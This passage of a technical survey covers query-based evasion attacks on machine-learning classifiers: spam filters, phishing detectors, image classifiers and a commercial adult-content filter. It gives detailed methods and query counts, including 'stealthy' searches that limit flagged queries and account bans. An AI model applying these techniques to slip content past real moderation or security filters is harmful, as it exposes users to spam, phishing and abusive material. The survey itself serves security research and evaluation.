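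This method fails when features are yes-or-no, because they can't be changed by fractional amounts. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is then NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast general method for it. They still found a method that evades the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker.

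For example, Biggio's toy spam filter blocks any message that scores above zero. The spammer's ideal message contains "start", "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" and scores 6. Suppose the spammer also has a harmless message that contains only "university" and "campus" and scores −7. The two messages differ in seven words.

The spammer reverses these differences one at a time and keeps each reversal if the message still passes the filter. Removing "university" leaves a score of −4. Restoring "start", "bang" and "portfolio" raises it to 0, which still passes. Restoring "winner" or "year" would raise it to 1, and removing "campus" would raise it to 4, so those three differences stay.

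Next, the spammer tries to replace two differences with one. Restoring "winner" and "year" and adding "university" gives a score of 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, so the message passes. It now has its full sales pitch and two extra words. No single change would get it past the filter, because none lowers the score by 6.

The factor of 2 follows from the replacement step. Suppose the method has stopped, but another passing message needs fewer than half as many changes. Those changes must lower the score as far as the longer list does, so the best of them must lower it more than the two weakest changes in the longer list combined. The method could then have replaced those two with that one, so it would not have stopped.

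### The spam experiment

Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of this method on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could change only words from a list. For each filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times from different starting pairs of messages.

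| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median number of changes | Median cost relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 | 1.136 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 | 1.167 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 | 1.105 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 | 1.108 |
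| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 | 1.120 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 | 1.158 |

The attack came much closer to the optimum than the theorem guarantees, and its worst result was only 1.5 times the optimum. Attacking the maximum entropy filter took fewer queries because the filter had more large weights, so changing a few words was enough to get a message through.

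Shortening the word list from 23,000 to 1,000 words cut the median number of queries by a factor of ten or more and added at most 11 changes to the median message. The larger search therefore used most of its queries to avoid a small number of changes, and a spammer who does not mind adding a dozen extra words has little reason to run it.

These figures exclude runs in which the attack could not start because swapping words between the two messages never flipped the label in a way that identified a useful word. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get around this by editing the subject line or trying another pair of messages.

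On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable because an attacker can send them in parallel. That seems generous, since at one test message per second, the median attack on naive Bayes with the full dictionary would take three days and the longest would take 75 days. However, they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and noted that an attacker who knows the domain could succeed with far fewer queries.

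### Classifiers with a convex side

Few modern detectors are linear. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to any classifier whose blocked inputs or passing inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex. For an anomaly detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour, the set of passing inputs is convex because it is a ball.

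In near-optimal evasion, the attacker has to find an input that gets past the classifier and whose adversarial cost is at most $(1 + \epsilon)$ times the minimum. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features $D$ and in $L$, the number of steps in a binary search to that precision, which is roughly $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$.

When the blocked inputs form the convex set and the cost adds up the changes to each feature, as in Lowd and Meek, the inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond-shaped region around $x^A$. The diamond has $2D$ corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, it also blocks everything inside the diamond, because the blocked set is convex, so the minimal cost is at least $C$. If it passes any corner, the minimal cost is at most $C$. The attacker can therefore run a binary search on $C$, using up to $2D$ queries at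 each of $L$ steps, or $2DL$ in all.

Nelson and colleagues improved on this by mixing two ways of searching. The attacker first spends about $\sqrt{L}$ queries on one direction, and then checks the other directions at the distance that this suggests. Each round either narrows the range of possible costs considerably or rules out at least one direction for good. The number of queries is then of order

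$$L + \sqrt{L}\,D.$$

For 1,000 features and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $L$ is about 6.6 and the expression comes to about 2,600. However, a bound "of order" this size leaves out constant factors, which matter here. The proof gives a full bound of

$$L + \left(2\lceil\sqrt{L}\,\rceil + 1\right) \cdot 2D.$$

Rounding $L$ up to 7 gives the cleverer method a bound of 7 + 7 × 2,000 = 14,007 queries, while the plain search needs at most 2 × 1,000 × 7 = 14,000, so the cleverer method has no better guarantee at this precision. Its bound is lower when $L$ is large, for example 22,025 queries against 50,000 at $L = 25$. But that value of $L$ corresponds to finding the minimal cost to within about three parts in 100 million, which is more precision than any spammer needs.

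Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of $D$ and $L$. For 1,000 features, the best possible method therefore needs between 1,000 and 14,000 queries in the worst case.

The attacker needs far more queries when the convex set contains the passing inputs, as with the anomaly detector. The diamond may then touch that set in the middle of a face while the classifier still blocks all the corners. Nelson and colleagues used a method that takes random walks through the passing region and repeatedly cuts away the part too far from the input the attacker wants to send. It needs on the order of $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features this is $10^{15}$, or about 30 years at a million queries per second. The query count is polynomial in $D$, so the problem counts as efficiently solvable, but no attacker could make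 that many queries.

The measure of cost matters just as much. If the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance, the $l_2$ norm, the inputs within a given cost form a round ball, which has no corners. Checking that the classifier blocks the whole ball takes queries spread all over its surface. When the blocked set is convex, Nelson and colleagues proved that every method needs at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2 - 1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

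queries in the worst case. Even an attacker who would accept twice the minimal cost ($\epsilon = 1$) faces $(4/3)^{499}$ queries for 1,000 features, or about $10^{62}$.

This number is less reassuring for a defender than it seems. It is how many queries an attacker needs, in the worst case over all such classifiers, to guarantee that no much smaller change to the input would also evade detection. An attacker who will accept any sufficiently small change that works does not need that guarantee, and attacks on image classifiers routinely find small $l_2$ changes with a few thousand queries.

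### What the theory leaves out

*Classifier Evasion*, a position paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, listed the questions that these results leave open. In most detectors that use neural networks or many decision trees, neither the set of flagged inputs nor the set of passing inputs is convex. A search can then settle on a passing input far from $x^A$ and miss a closer one. If the passing inputs form several separate regions, one of them may lie arbitrarily close to $x^A$ without any query revealing it. The attacker loses the guarantee of a near-optimal result but may still find an input that passes.

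In the theory, the attacker can also submit any feature vector, even one that no real email could produce. A query with a real object may test a slightly different point from the one the attacker intended, because of side-effect features. Nelson and colleagues asked how to adapt the methods to such approximate queries.

The classifier also has to stay the same from the first query to the last. A filter that retrains on incoming mail may move its boundary during the search, and it may train on the attacker's test messages. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that training on these messages can help or hurt the filter. If the operator labels them all as spam, evasion becomes harder, but the filter may also begin to block legitimate mail that resembles them.

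Finally, the attacker may see more than a label. If a linear model with $D$ features returns its score, the attacker can calculate every weight exactly with $D + 1$ queries. For 1,000 features, recovering the entire model takes 1,001 queries, while the bound for finding a single near-optimal input from labels alone is about 14,000.

### How decision-based attacks work

Attacks on neural networks still use binary search, but without the guarantees. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the plan that most decision-based attacks share. Let $x$ be the original image and $\theta$ a direction in which to change it. The distance from $x$ to the model's decision boundary along $\theta$ is $g(\theta)$, and the attack searches for the direction that minimizes this distance.

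The attack starts with an image that the model classifies differently from $x$, and takes $\theta$ as the direction from $x$ towards that image. The label changes somewhere between the two images. The attack queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

The attack then has to improve the direction without access to a gradient. An attack called OPT tilts $\theta$ by $n$ small random amounts $r_1, \dots, r_n$, measures the distance to the boundary along each tilted direction, and combines the results:

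$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g(\theta) - g(\theta + r_i)\big)\, r_i.$$

Tilts that bring the boundary closer get a positive weight and the others a negative one, so moving along $\delta$ tends to shorten the distance to the boundary. The attack uses more queries to choose how far to move along $\delta$, then repeats the cycle from the new direction.

Each term in OPT's sum requires its own binary search. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump replace the measured difference with a single query that shows only which side of the boundary a probe falls on, and they count the probe as +1 or −1 accordingly. With 100 probes and ten queries per binary search, this reduces the number of queries for one estimate from about 1,000 to 100. The estimate is noisier, but the attacker can make many more estimates with the same number of queries.

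The Boundary Attack, the oldest of this group, makes small random changes of direction and keeps those that shorten the distance, without estimating a gradient. RayS is also greedy but searches a much smaller space. It moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. At each step it flips the signs within a rectangle of the image and uses one query to check whether this helps, running a binary search only if it does. This suits the $l_\infty$ norm, which measures only the largest change to any value, so moving every value by that amount does not increase the distance.

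Debenedetti and colleagues compared the attacks on a standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and counted any wrong label as a success. The table lists how many queries each attack needed to reduce the median change to the target size.

| Attack | Norm and target distance | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | $l_2$, 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | $l_2$, 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | $l_2$, 10 | 2,873 |
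| HopSkipJump | $l_2$, 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 328 |

Debenedetti and colleagues write that the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. This figure and the 328 for RayS do not measure the same thing, so the 300-fold difference between them does not show how much attacks have improved. Debenedetti and colleagues give no norm or distance for the larger figure, and in their own comparison the Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries. With the norm and distance held fixed, HopSkipJump used about a sixth as many queries as OPT, and RayS used about an eleventh as many as HopSkipJump.

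The two target distances also differ. An image for this network typically has 224 by 224 pixels and therefore about 150,000 colour values. RayS changes all of them by 8/255, which gives an $l_2$ distance of about 12 and would miss the $l_2$ target of 10. The query counts are for the median image, so a budget of 328 queries would give RayS an attack success rate of roughly 50%.

RayS also has trouble finding very small changes, and HopSkipJump overtakes it when the budget is large enough. Debenedetti and colleagues consider that range unimportant in practice, because the changes RayS finds are probably small enough for a real attacker. (They also count how many of the queries the target flags, which matters more to an attacker than the total if a flagged query can cost an account.)

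Binary search runs into difficulty when the target accepts only real objects, such as image files. Debenedetti and colleagues ran RayS against a commercial detector of nudity and other adult content. Colour values in ordinary image files are rounded to steps of 1/255, about four times as coarse as the precision RayS normally uses. The attack cannot detect an improvement smaller than one step, so it rejects directions that would have helped. The commercial detector was much harder to evade than the research models, and the researchers suspect that this rounding was the reason.

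Programs and web pages fit the geometric picture even less well, since there is no halfway point between a working piece of malware and a spreadsheet editor. Attackers have to choose from a list of separate changes, as in Lowd and Meek's search over words.

### Feedback, starting point and stopping rule

A query count means little without the conditions under which the attack ran. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knows and sees. They found that papers often compare attacks that rely on different assumptions.

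The number of queries an attacker needs depends most on the feedback the classifier returns. Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries, the best attack using only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks using the scores for all classes almost always succeeded. Their comparison comes from a discussion of targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label out of many. A security classifier usually has only two labels, so any error on a harmful input is the one the attacker wants. The gap in success rates may be smaller for these classifiers, but the linear case suggests that it does not disappear.

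Extra feedback helps only if the attack can use it. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a leading score-based attack, to a service that returns only the top score. The adapted version clearly beat the existing attack for that setting, but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. An evaluation should therefore include attacks that need less information than the attacker has, because one of them may be the strongest.

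The starting point can matter almost as much as the feedback. The Square Attack needed 2,317 queries on average when it started from scratch. Suya and colleagues gave the attacker four substitute models, held privately as stand-ins for the target. They used the substitutes to prepare an adversarial example for each image and ran the Square Attack only on the images where that example failed. The average fell to 117 queries, and both versions succeeded on every image. A published attack that used the same four models in a more elaborate way had needed 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images.

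An average of 117 does not mean that a typical image took about 117 queries. Suppose the prepared example worked at once for 95% of images and the other 5% took the usual 2,317 queries. The average would be

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2{,}317 \approx 117,$$

although almost every image took a single query. For an attacker with a budget of ten queries, the share of images that succeed within ten is a far more useful number than the average.

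Some inputs are also easy for any attack. In one of Suya and colleagues' tests, the Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which adds random noise before the attack has received any feedback. If a paper reports 50% success at a small budget, noise alone may therefore have been enough for most of those successes. Testing random changes under the same limits would show how much the search contributes.

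The query count also depends on when the attack stops. A decision-based attack on an image classifier starts with a misclassified image and uses all its queries to make the change smaller, so its query count is the number needed to reach a chosen distance from the original image. That distance has no obvious counterpart for malware, so an evaluation there can end the search as soon as the classifier labels a working file benign.

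Which attack performs better can depend on whether queries or computing time is limited. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the target model's answers so far and uses it to choose each new query. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often at small query budgets, but its calculations are slow, and RayS did better when both had the same amount of time. Someone attacking a monitored service would probably prefer the Bayesian attack, while someone with unlimited private access to the target model, for example on their own device, would prefer RayS.

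Attacking a substitute model uses no queries to the target, so an attacker can continue for as long as it helps. Researchers conventionally stop after a fixed number of steps, often 10 or 40. When Suya and colleagues ran the attacks for longer, one attack's success rate against the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Success on the substitute is a poor signal for when to stop, since it reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. Running an attack for longer does not always help. For example, success against one hardened model peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack still seemed to be making progress on the substitute.

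### Phishing detectors and a budget of 36 queries

An attacker with a good list of changes can need far fewer queries than attacks on image classifiers do. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) attacked phishing detectors that classify a web page from 22 features of its HTML code, such as the balance between internal and external links. Some versions also used features of the web address.

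The researchers studied how each feature worked, then assembled 16 changes to the code, 14 of them new, that together affected all 22 features. Every change leaves the page looking and working as before. Eleven of them have their full effect the first time, so the attack tries each of these once and keeps it if the detector's score falls. The other five, which add hidden elements, can have more effect when repeated. The attack tries all five in each of five rounds and keeps the best one if it lowers the score. This gives a budget of 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries per page.

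Montaruli and colleagues tested the attack on 100 phishing pages and three types of model. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate pages. For comparison, they ran two earlier attacks that use no queries. One adds 50 hidden links to every page. The other assumes the attacker knows one of the detector's rules and adds just enough links to satisfy it.

| Model | Features | Detected, no attack | Detected, 50 links added | Detected, links fitted to one rule | Detected, query-based attack |
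|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | HTML | 81% | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| Neural network | HTML and address | 94% | 93% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest | HTML | 95% | 90% | 79% | 0% |
| Random forest | HTML and address | 97% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | HTML | 72% | 51% | 53% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | HTML and address | 86% | 77% | 72% | 0% |

The detection rate fell to zero within 30 queries for all six detectors. The eleven one-off changes had already brought it below 50% for five of them and to 53% for the sixth, the random forest with both sets of features. Detectors that used features of the web address were evaded too, although the attack never changed the address.

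The count is low in large part because of what the attacker knew beforehand. Montaruli and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, because the attacker cannot see the model or its exact features. But they designed the changes around features described in the research literature, and the target detectors used those same features. An image attack has to search across some 150,000 colour values, while this one chooses among 16 changes that its designers already expected to work. Against a detector with unfamiliar features, some of the changes might do nothing, and the rest might not be enough.

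The experiment also does not show how much the queries contributed. McFadden and colleagues distinguish the changes available to an attacker from the strategy for choosing among them, and the new attack differed from the earlier ones in both. The earlier attacks had one type of change and no feedback, whereas the new one had 16 changes and feedback on each. A fairer comparison would apply the same 16 changes without any queries. The drop in the first eleven queries suggests that the changes themselves account for much of the attack's effect, although the attacker still used the score to discard those that didn't help.

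Many real attackers cannot see that score. A phisher who sees only whether a browser warns visitors might have to combine several changes before the verdict changed. Montaruli and colleagues say the method could in principle work from labels alone, but they did not test this, and they leave commercial detectors to future work. Thirty queries is therefore a credible count for an attacker who can guess the features and read the score, but the number is still unknown for one who sees only the verdict.

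## What each query and each change costs the attacker

A plain query count gives every query equal weight. That suits a service that charges a fixed fee per query, but the operator of a security classifier acts on flagged inputs, so those queries carry more risk for the attacker. A social media account can upload hundreds of holiday photographs without consequence, but it could be suspended after a few dozen uploads that the filter flags as nudity.

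Debenedetti and colleagues therefore price flagged queries separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Every query costs the attacker $c_0$, which covers things like bandwidth and rate limits. A query that the classifier flags costs a further $c_{\text{flagged}}$, which covers things like replacing a banned account. This extra cost depends only on the classifier's verdict, so a picture of a puppy that the filter mistakes for nudity costs $c_0 + c_{\text{flagged}}$, while a successful adversarial example costs only $c_0$.

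Attacks designed to save queries do badly when measured by the number of flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues counted these in their comparison of decision-based attacks on ImageNet, treating a query as flagged whenever the classifier returned the image's original label.

| Attack | Norm | Flagged queries | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $l_2$ | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | $l_2$ | 3,843 | 84% |
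| Sign-OPT | $l_2$ | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | $l_2$ | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | $l_\infty$ | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | $l_\infty$ | 244 | 74% |

These attacks probe the decision boundary, and about half of the probes land on the wrong side of it. The share is higher for the Boundary Attack and RayS, largely because they find better directions by trial and error, and most trials fail.

Score-based attacks are no stealthier. They typically start from the harmful input and lower its score step by step, so the target flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. The attack on phishing detectors that needed at most 30 queries per page works this way, so almost all of those queries could carry a penalty.

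Many researchers still count all queries equally. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a decision-based attack designed to save queries of any kind. Some research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to comply with forbidden requests) also treats queries alike. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for a fixed budget of calls to the target, partly because repeated hostile queries can lead to warnings or suspension, but its budget counts all calls equally. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful attack a lower score the more steps it takes, regardless of how the target responded. The penalty is small, since even a success that uses every permitted step scores at least 0.8 out of 1.

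### Searching with few flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that measuring the distance to the boundary with few flagged queries is the same as the egg-dropping problem, a puzzle that asks for the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, given a limited supply of eggs. A flagged query corresponds to a broken egg.

Suppose the attacker divides the path from a passing image to the original harmful image into 1,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, about 5 of them flagged. A line search starts at the passing image and moves one step at a time until the filter flags a query. It takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A two-stage search moves in strides of about 32 steps until a query is flagged, then goes back one stride and continues in single steps. It needs at most about $2\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 63$ queries, two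 of them flagged.

Which search is cheapest depends on the price ratio $r = c_{\text{flagged}}/c_0$.

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost in units of $c_0$ | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 | $10 + 5r$ | $r$ is below about 18 |
| Two-stage | 63 | 2 | $63 + 2r$ | $r$ is between 18 and 937 |
| Line | 1,000 | 1 | $1{,}000 + r$ | $r$ is above 937 |

The limits come from setting neighbouring costs equal. For example, $10 + 5r = 63 + 2r$ gives $r = 53/3 \approx 17.7$. The table assumes that the line and two-stage searches both take as many queries as possible. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the path, they take about 500 and 32 queries on average, and the limits fall to about 7 and 470.

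Counting flagged queries separately also changes which attack design looks best. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump save queries by replacing OPT's distance measurements with single probes. Half of those probes are flagged, so the attacker learns about two bits per flagged query. Measuring a distance with a line search over 1,000 steps yields about ten bits for one flagged query. OPT's distance measurements are therefore a good way to reduce flagged queries, even though they use more queries in total.

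Debenedetti and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, OPT's gradient estimator needs $d^2$ times fewer flagged queries, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a photograph with 150,000 colour values, that factor is over 20 billion. In their experiments, OPT with line searches beat HopSkipJump by a factor of 1.4. The theorem describes how the number of flagged queries grows with problem size, so it is a poor guide to the saving on any particular image.

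### How much the stealthy attacks save

Debenedetti and colleagues call attacks stealthy if they are designed to make fewer flagged queries. They tested stealthy versions of existing attacks on ImageNet, on a classifier that separates dogs from everything else, and on an openly available filter for sexual content. Each test used 500 images and allowed at most 1,000 flagged queries per image. They also let RayS stop a line search early once it had found a distance at least 10% shorter than the current one, which often avoided a flagged query.

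The table gives the results for the median ImageNet image. The counts for the modified attacks follow from the ratios Debenedetti and colleagues report.

| Attack | Norm and target distance | Flagged queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 244 | 84 |
| RayS, two-stage search and early stopping | $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 138 | 77 |
| RayS, line search and early stopping | $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 103 | 287 |
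| HopSkipJump, original | $l_2$, 10 | 953 | 799 |
| OPT, line search | $l_2$, 10 | 686 | 1.67 million |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's gradient estimate and line search | $l_2$, 10 | 611 | 1.13 million |

RayS with the two-stage search improves on the original in both query counts, so an attacker would prefer it whatever the penalty for a flag. The full line search costs less than the original RayS once that penalty exceeds about half the cost of an ordinary query. The modified HopSkipJump saves 342 flagged queries but makes more than a million extra ordinary ones, so it is worthwhile only if $r$ is above about 3,300.

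To estimate the real ratio $r$, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at the published rules of two platforms. Meta restricts an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but lets users upload 1,000 photos to an album. X allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends accounts after "repeated violations", which they guess means five to ten. They conclude that $r$ is between 1,000 and 10,000. The stealthy versions of RayS are clearly worthwhile anywhere in that range. The modified HopSkipJump breaks even at a ratio within the range, so it is unclear from these rules whether it would save a real attacker anything.

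### A commercial image filter

Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of adult content using 200 ImageNet images that the open filter had labelled as sexual content. The detector returns a score from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. The original RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The stealthy version needed 311 queries to reach the same median, of which the detector flagged 79.

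The attack probably needed a change four times as large as the 8/255 used against the research models because colour values are rounded to 8 bits, which hampers RayS. The changes were noticeable, but the images still showed the same content. The rounding also limits how many extra queries stealth requires, because a line search can take at most 255 steps. This may explain why the stealthy attack needed only 38% more queries in total.

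If an account lasts for seven violations, the stealthy attacker needs 12 accounts to prepare one image and the ordinary attacker needs 25. A patient attacker could use fewer by waiting, since Meta's penalty for seven violations is only a day's restriction. The test was lenient in that the detector, a paid service whose customers are expected to send it nudity, punished nobody. The experiment therefore shows how many flags an attack on a platform might cause, but not how the platform would react.

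### When ordinary queries also cost something

Stealthy attacks give ordinary queries almost no weight. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object that a million ordinary queries may still take substantial resources. They estimate that the modified HopSkipJump makes about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, at ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts per account per day, the ordinary queries require about 400 accounts posting for a day, or one account posting for more than a year.

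Based on Debenedetti and colleagues' counts, the figure seems to be lower, about 190,000 ordinary queries per 100 flagged ones. The attacker would still need nearly 80 accounts for the ordinary queries, so the objection holds.

Salmani and colleagues adapt attacks to any cost ratio between flagged and ordinary queries. They write $c^*$ for the total cost of a flagged query when an ordinary query costs 1, so $c^* = 1 + r$. Their search divides the remaining interval in the ratio $1 : c^*$, with the shorter part next to the passing image. At $c^* = 9$, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way from the passing image to the other end. The chance of a flag is then one in ten, and a flag rules out nine tenths of the interval. The expected cost of flags, $9 \times 0.1$, equals the expected cost of passes, $1 \times 0.9$. At $c^* = 1$ the method is ordinary binary search, and as $c^*$ grows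 it approaches a line search. With $c^* = 1{,}000$, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method.

Salmani and colleagues also change how attacks estimate a gradient. HopSkipJump sends random probes around a point on the boundary, so about half are flagged. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the probes into the passing region, which makes flags rarer, and give each flagged probe more weight. If 90% of the probes pass, a flagged probe counts nine times as much as a passing one. If the centre moves so far that every probe passes, the attacker learns nothing about the boundary. The best distance therefore balances fewer flags against more information, and calculating it assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the probes.

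On 500 ImageNet images, the benefit depended strongly on $c^*$, the number of unflagged queries that one flagged query counts as. With $c^* = 2$ and a total budget of 10,000, the changes to HopSkipJump reduced its median $l_2$ distance on one network only from 2.24 to 2.13. With $c^* = 1{,}000$ and a budget of 250,000, which covers only about 500 queries if half of them are flagged, they reduced it from 23.7 to 12.3. Even the improved version missed the distance of 10 that Debenedetti and colleagues used as a target, although a newer attack called CGBA, modified in the same way, reached about 6. The modified attacks also beat the stealthy HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted. The experiments used image classifiers and assumed values of $c^*$, so the results support the method but not any particular estimate of what an attack on a platform would cost.

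Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, writing that "even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert defenders". They compare this to a login page that locks an account after a few wrong passwords. The cost formula has no such limit and assigns the same cost to every flagged query, even though the hundredth may be the one that starts an investigation.

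Suppose, as an invented example, that each flagged query has a 1% chance of leading to an investigation that ends the attack. An attacker would get through 79 flagged queries 45% of the time, and through 172 only 18% of the time. The modified HopSkipJump, with 611 flagged queries, would escape investigation about once in 500 attempts. Reducing flags is then worth more than the formula suggests, but even the stealthiest attacks remain risky. Eykholt and colleagues do not measure how many flags operators tolerate. Their objection is strongest where accounts are expensive or the operator can connect them, because the attacker then can't cheaply spread the queries over many unrelated accounts.

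### The price of changing a phishing page

Changing the object also has a cost. Lowd and Meek's theory assigned one to each feature, and *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to phishing websites. Its dataset describes 11,055 sites by 30 features, each with the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). The attacker can only raise values, which corresponds to removing suspicious signs.

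| Kind of feature | Examples | Price of one step up | Price from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, security certificate, where a form sends its data | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, visitor traffic | 4 | 8 |

One unit stands for a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units stand for a change that takes several weeks. Allagan and colleagues base this scale on research that found the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours. A phisher can get a free certificate in that time but cannot turn a newly registered domain into an old one.

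The minimal evasion cost of a phishing page $x$ is the price of the cheapest set of edits that makes the classifier $f$ accept it:

$$\mathrm{MEC}(x) = \min \{\, C(x \to x') : f(x') = +1 \,\}.$$

Allagan and colleagues compute the lowest-cost evasion as a shortest path. Every combination of feature values is a point in a network, and every permitted edit is a link whose length is its cost. The algorithm always moves to the unexamined point that costs least to reach, so the first point it examines that the classifier accepts must be the lowest-cost evasion. If a page has a suspicious certificate and a suspiciously young domain, and fixing either one would be enough, the algorithm finds the certificate fix at a cost of 2 before it reaches the domain fix at a cost of 8.

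The study tested logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted decision trees on 300 phishing pages that all four models had detected. The models' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median evasion cost was 2 units for every model, and the maximum for any page was 18. Each model's three most-edited features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the edits. For one of the boosted-tree models, these were the page's links, its certificate and the destination of its form.

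Allagan and colleagues attribute the shared median to what they call a cost floor. If at least half of the detected pages can each evade the classifier with a single edit at the lowest available price, the median evasion cost cannot exceed that price. They conclude that no classifier can exceed this limit unless the features or their prices change.

The first statement is true almost by definition, but the conclusion is too strong. The share of pages that one easy edit can disguise depends on the classifier, and it might be much lower for a model that gives little weight to easily changed features. With all 30 features, the share at the minimum cost was only 31%, so that minimum does not explain why the median was 2. The experiment itself is better evidence, because four quite different models, trained in the usual way, all relied heavily on features that are easy to change.

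Removing easily changed features helped only when none were left. Allagan and colleagues first tried eight features chosen to favour infrastructure, but these still included the certificate. The median stayed at 2, and nearly every evasion began with the certificate. They then prevented phishers from turning a suspicious infrastructure feature into a fully legitimate one. The three tree-based models resisted every permitted attack on 17% to 19% of pages, but the median for the remaining pages was still 2. The smaller feature set also reduced accuracy, for example from 96.5% to 90.4% for the most accurate model.

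These costs apply to an attacker who can query the classifier without limit. A simpler search restricted to 50 queries did almost as well. With all 30 features and an attacker budget of two units, the share of pages that withstood the attack was at most 8 percentage points higher than under the unlimited search, and the difference shrank with 100 or 500 queries. This small difference is plausible because a page has at most 60 possible single edits, and only a few of them matter. When one or two low-cost changes are enough to evade the classifier, a limit of 50 queries gives the defender little protection. A limit of five might give much more, but Allagan and colleagues did not test one.

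The values assigned to feature changes measure difficulty, not money, and doubling them for surface features simply doubled the median from 2 to 4. The finding that the attack concentrates on a few easily changed features is more informative, since it held under every change of values that Allagan and colleagues tried. The attack edits feature values directly, without building a page. The researchers call their attacker weaker than a real one, who could also add harmless content, but this is true only if a phisher can change each feature separately at the listed difficulty. The dataset is old and lacks many signals that modern detectors use.

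### Human effort

An attacker also spends time working out what to change. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the records of a 2021 anti-phishing competition. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability of phishing, and an evasion counted if it fell below 0.1. The rules ranked contestants by successful evasions, then by fewest queries. The competition lasted 42 days, and four teams achieved all 70 evasions.

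| Place | Queries | Day of last submission | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 | Two people with expert knowledge of HTML |
| 2 | 343 | 41 | Unpublished |
| 3 | 608 | 12 | One person with expert knowledge |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated |

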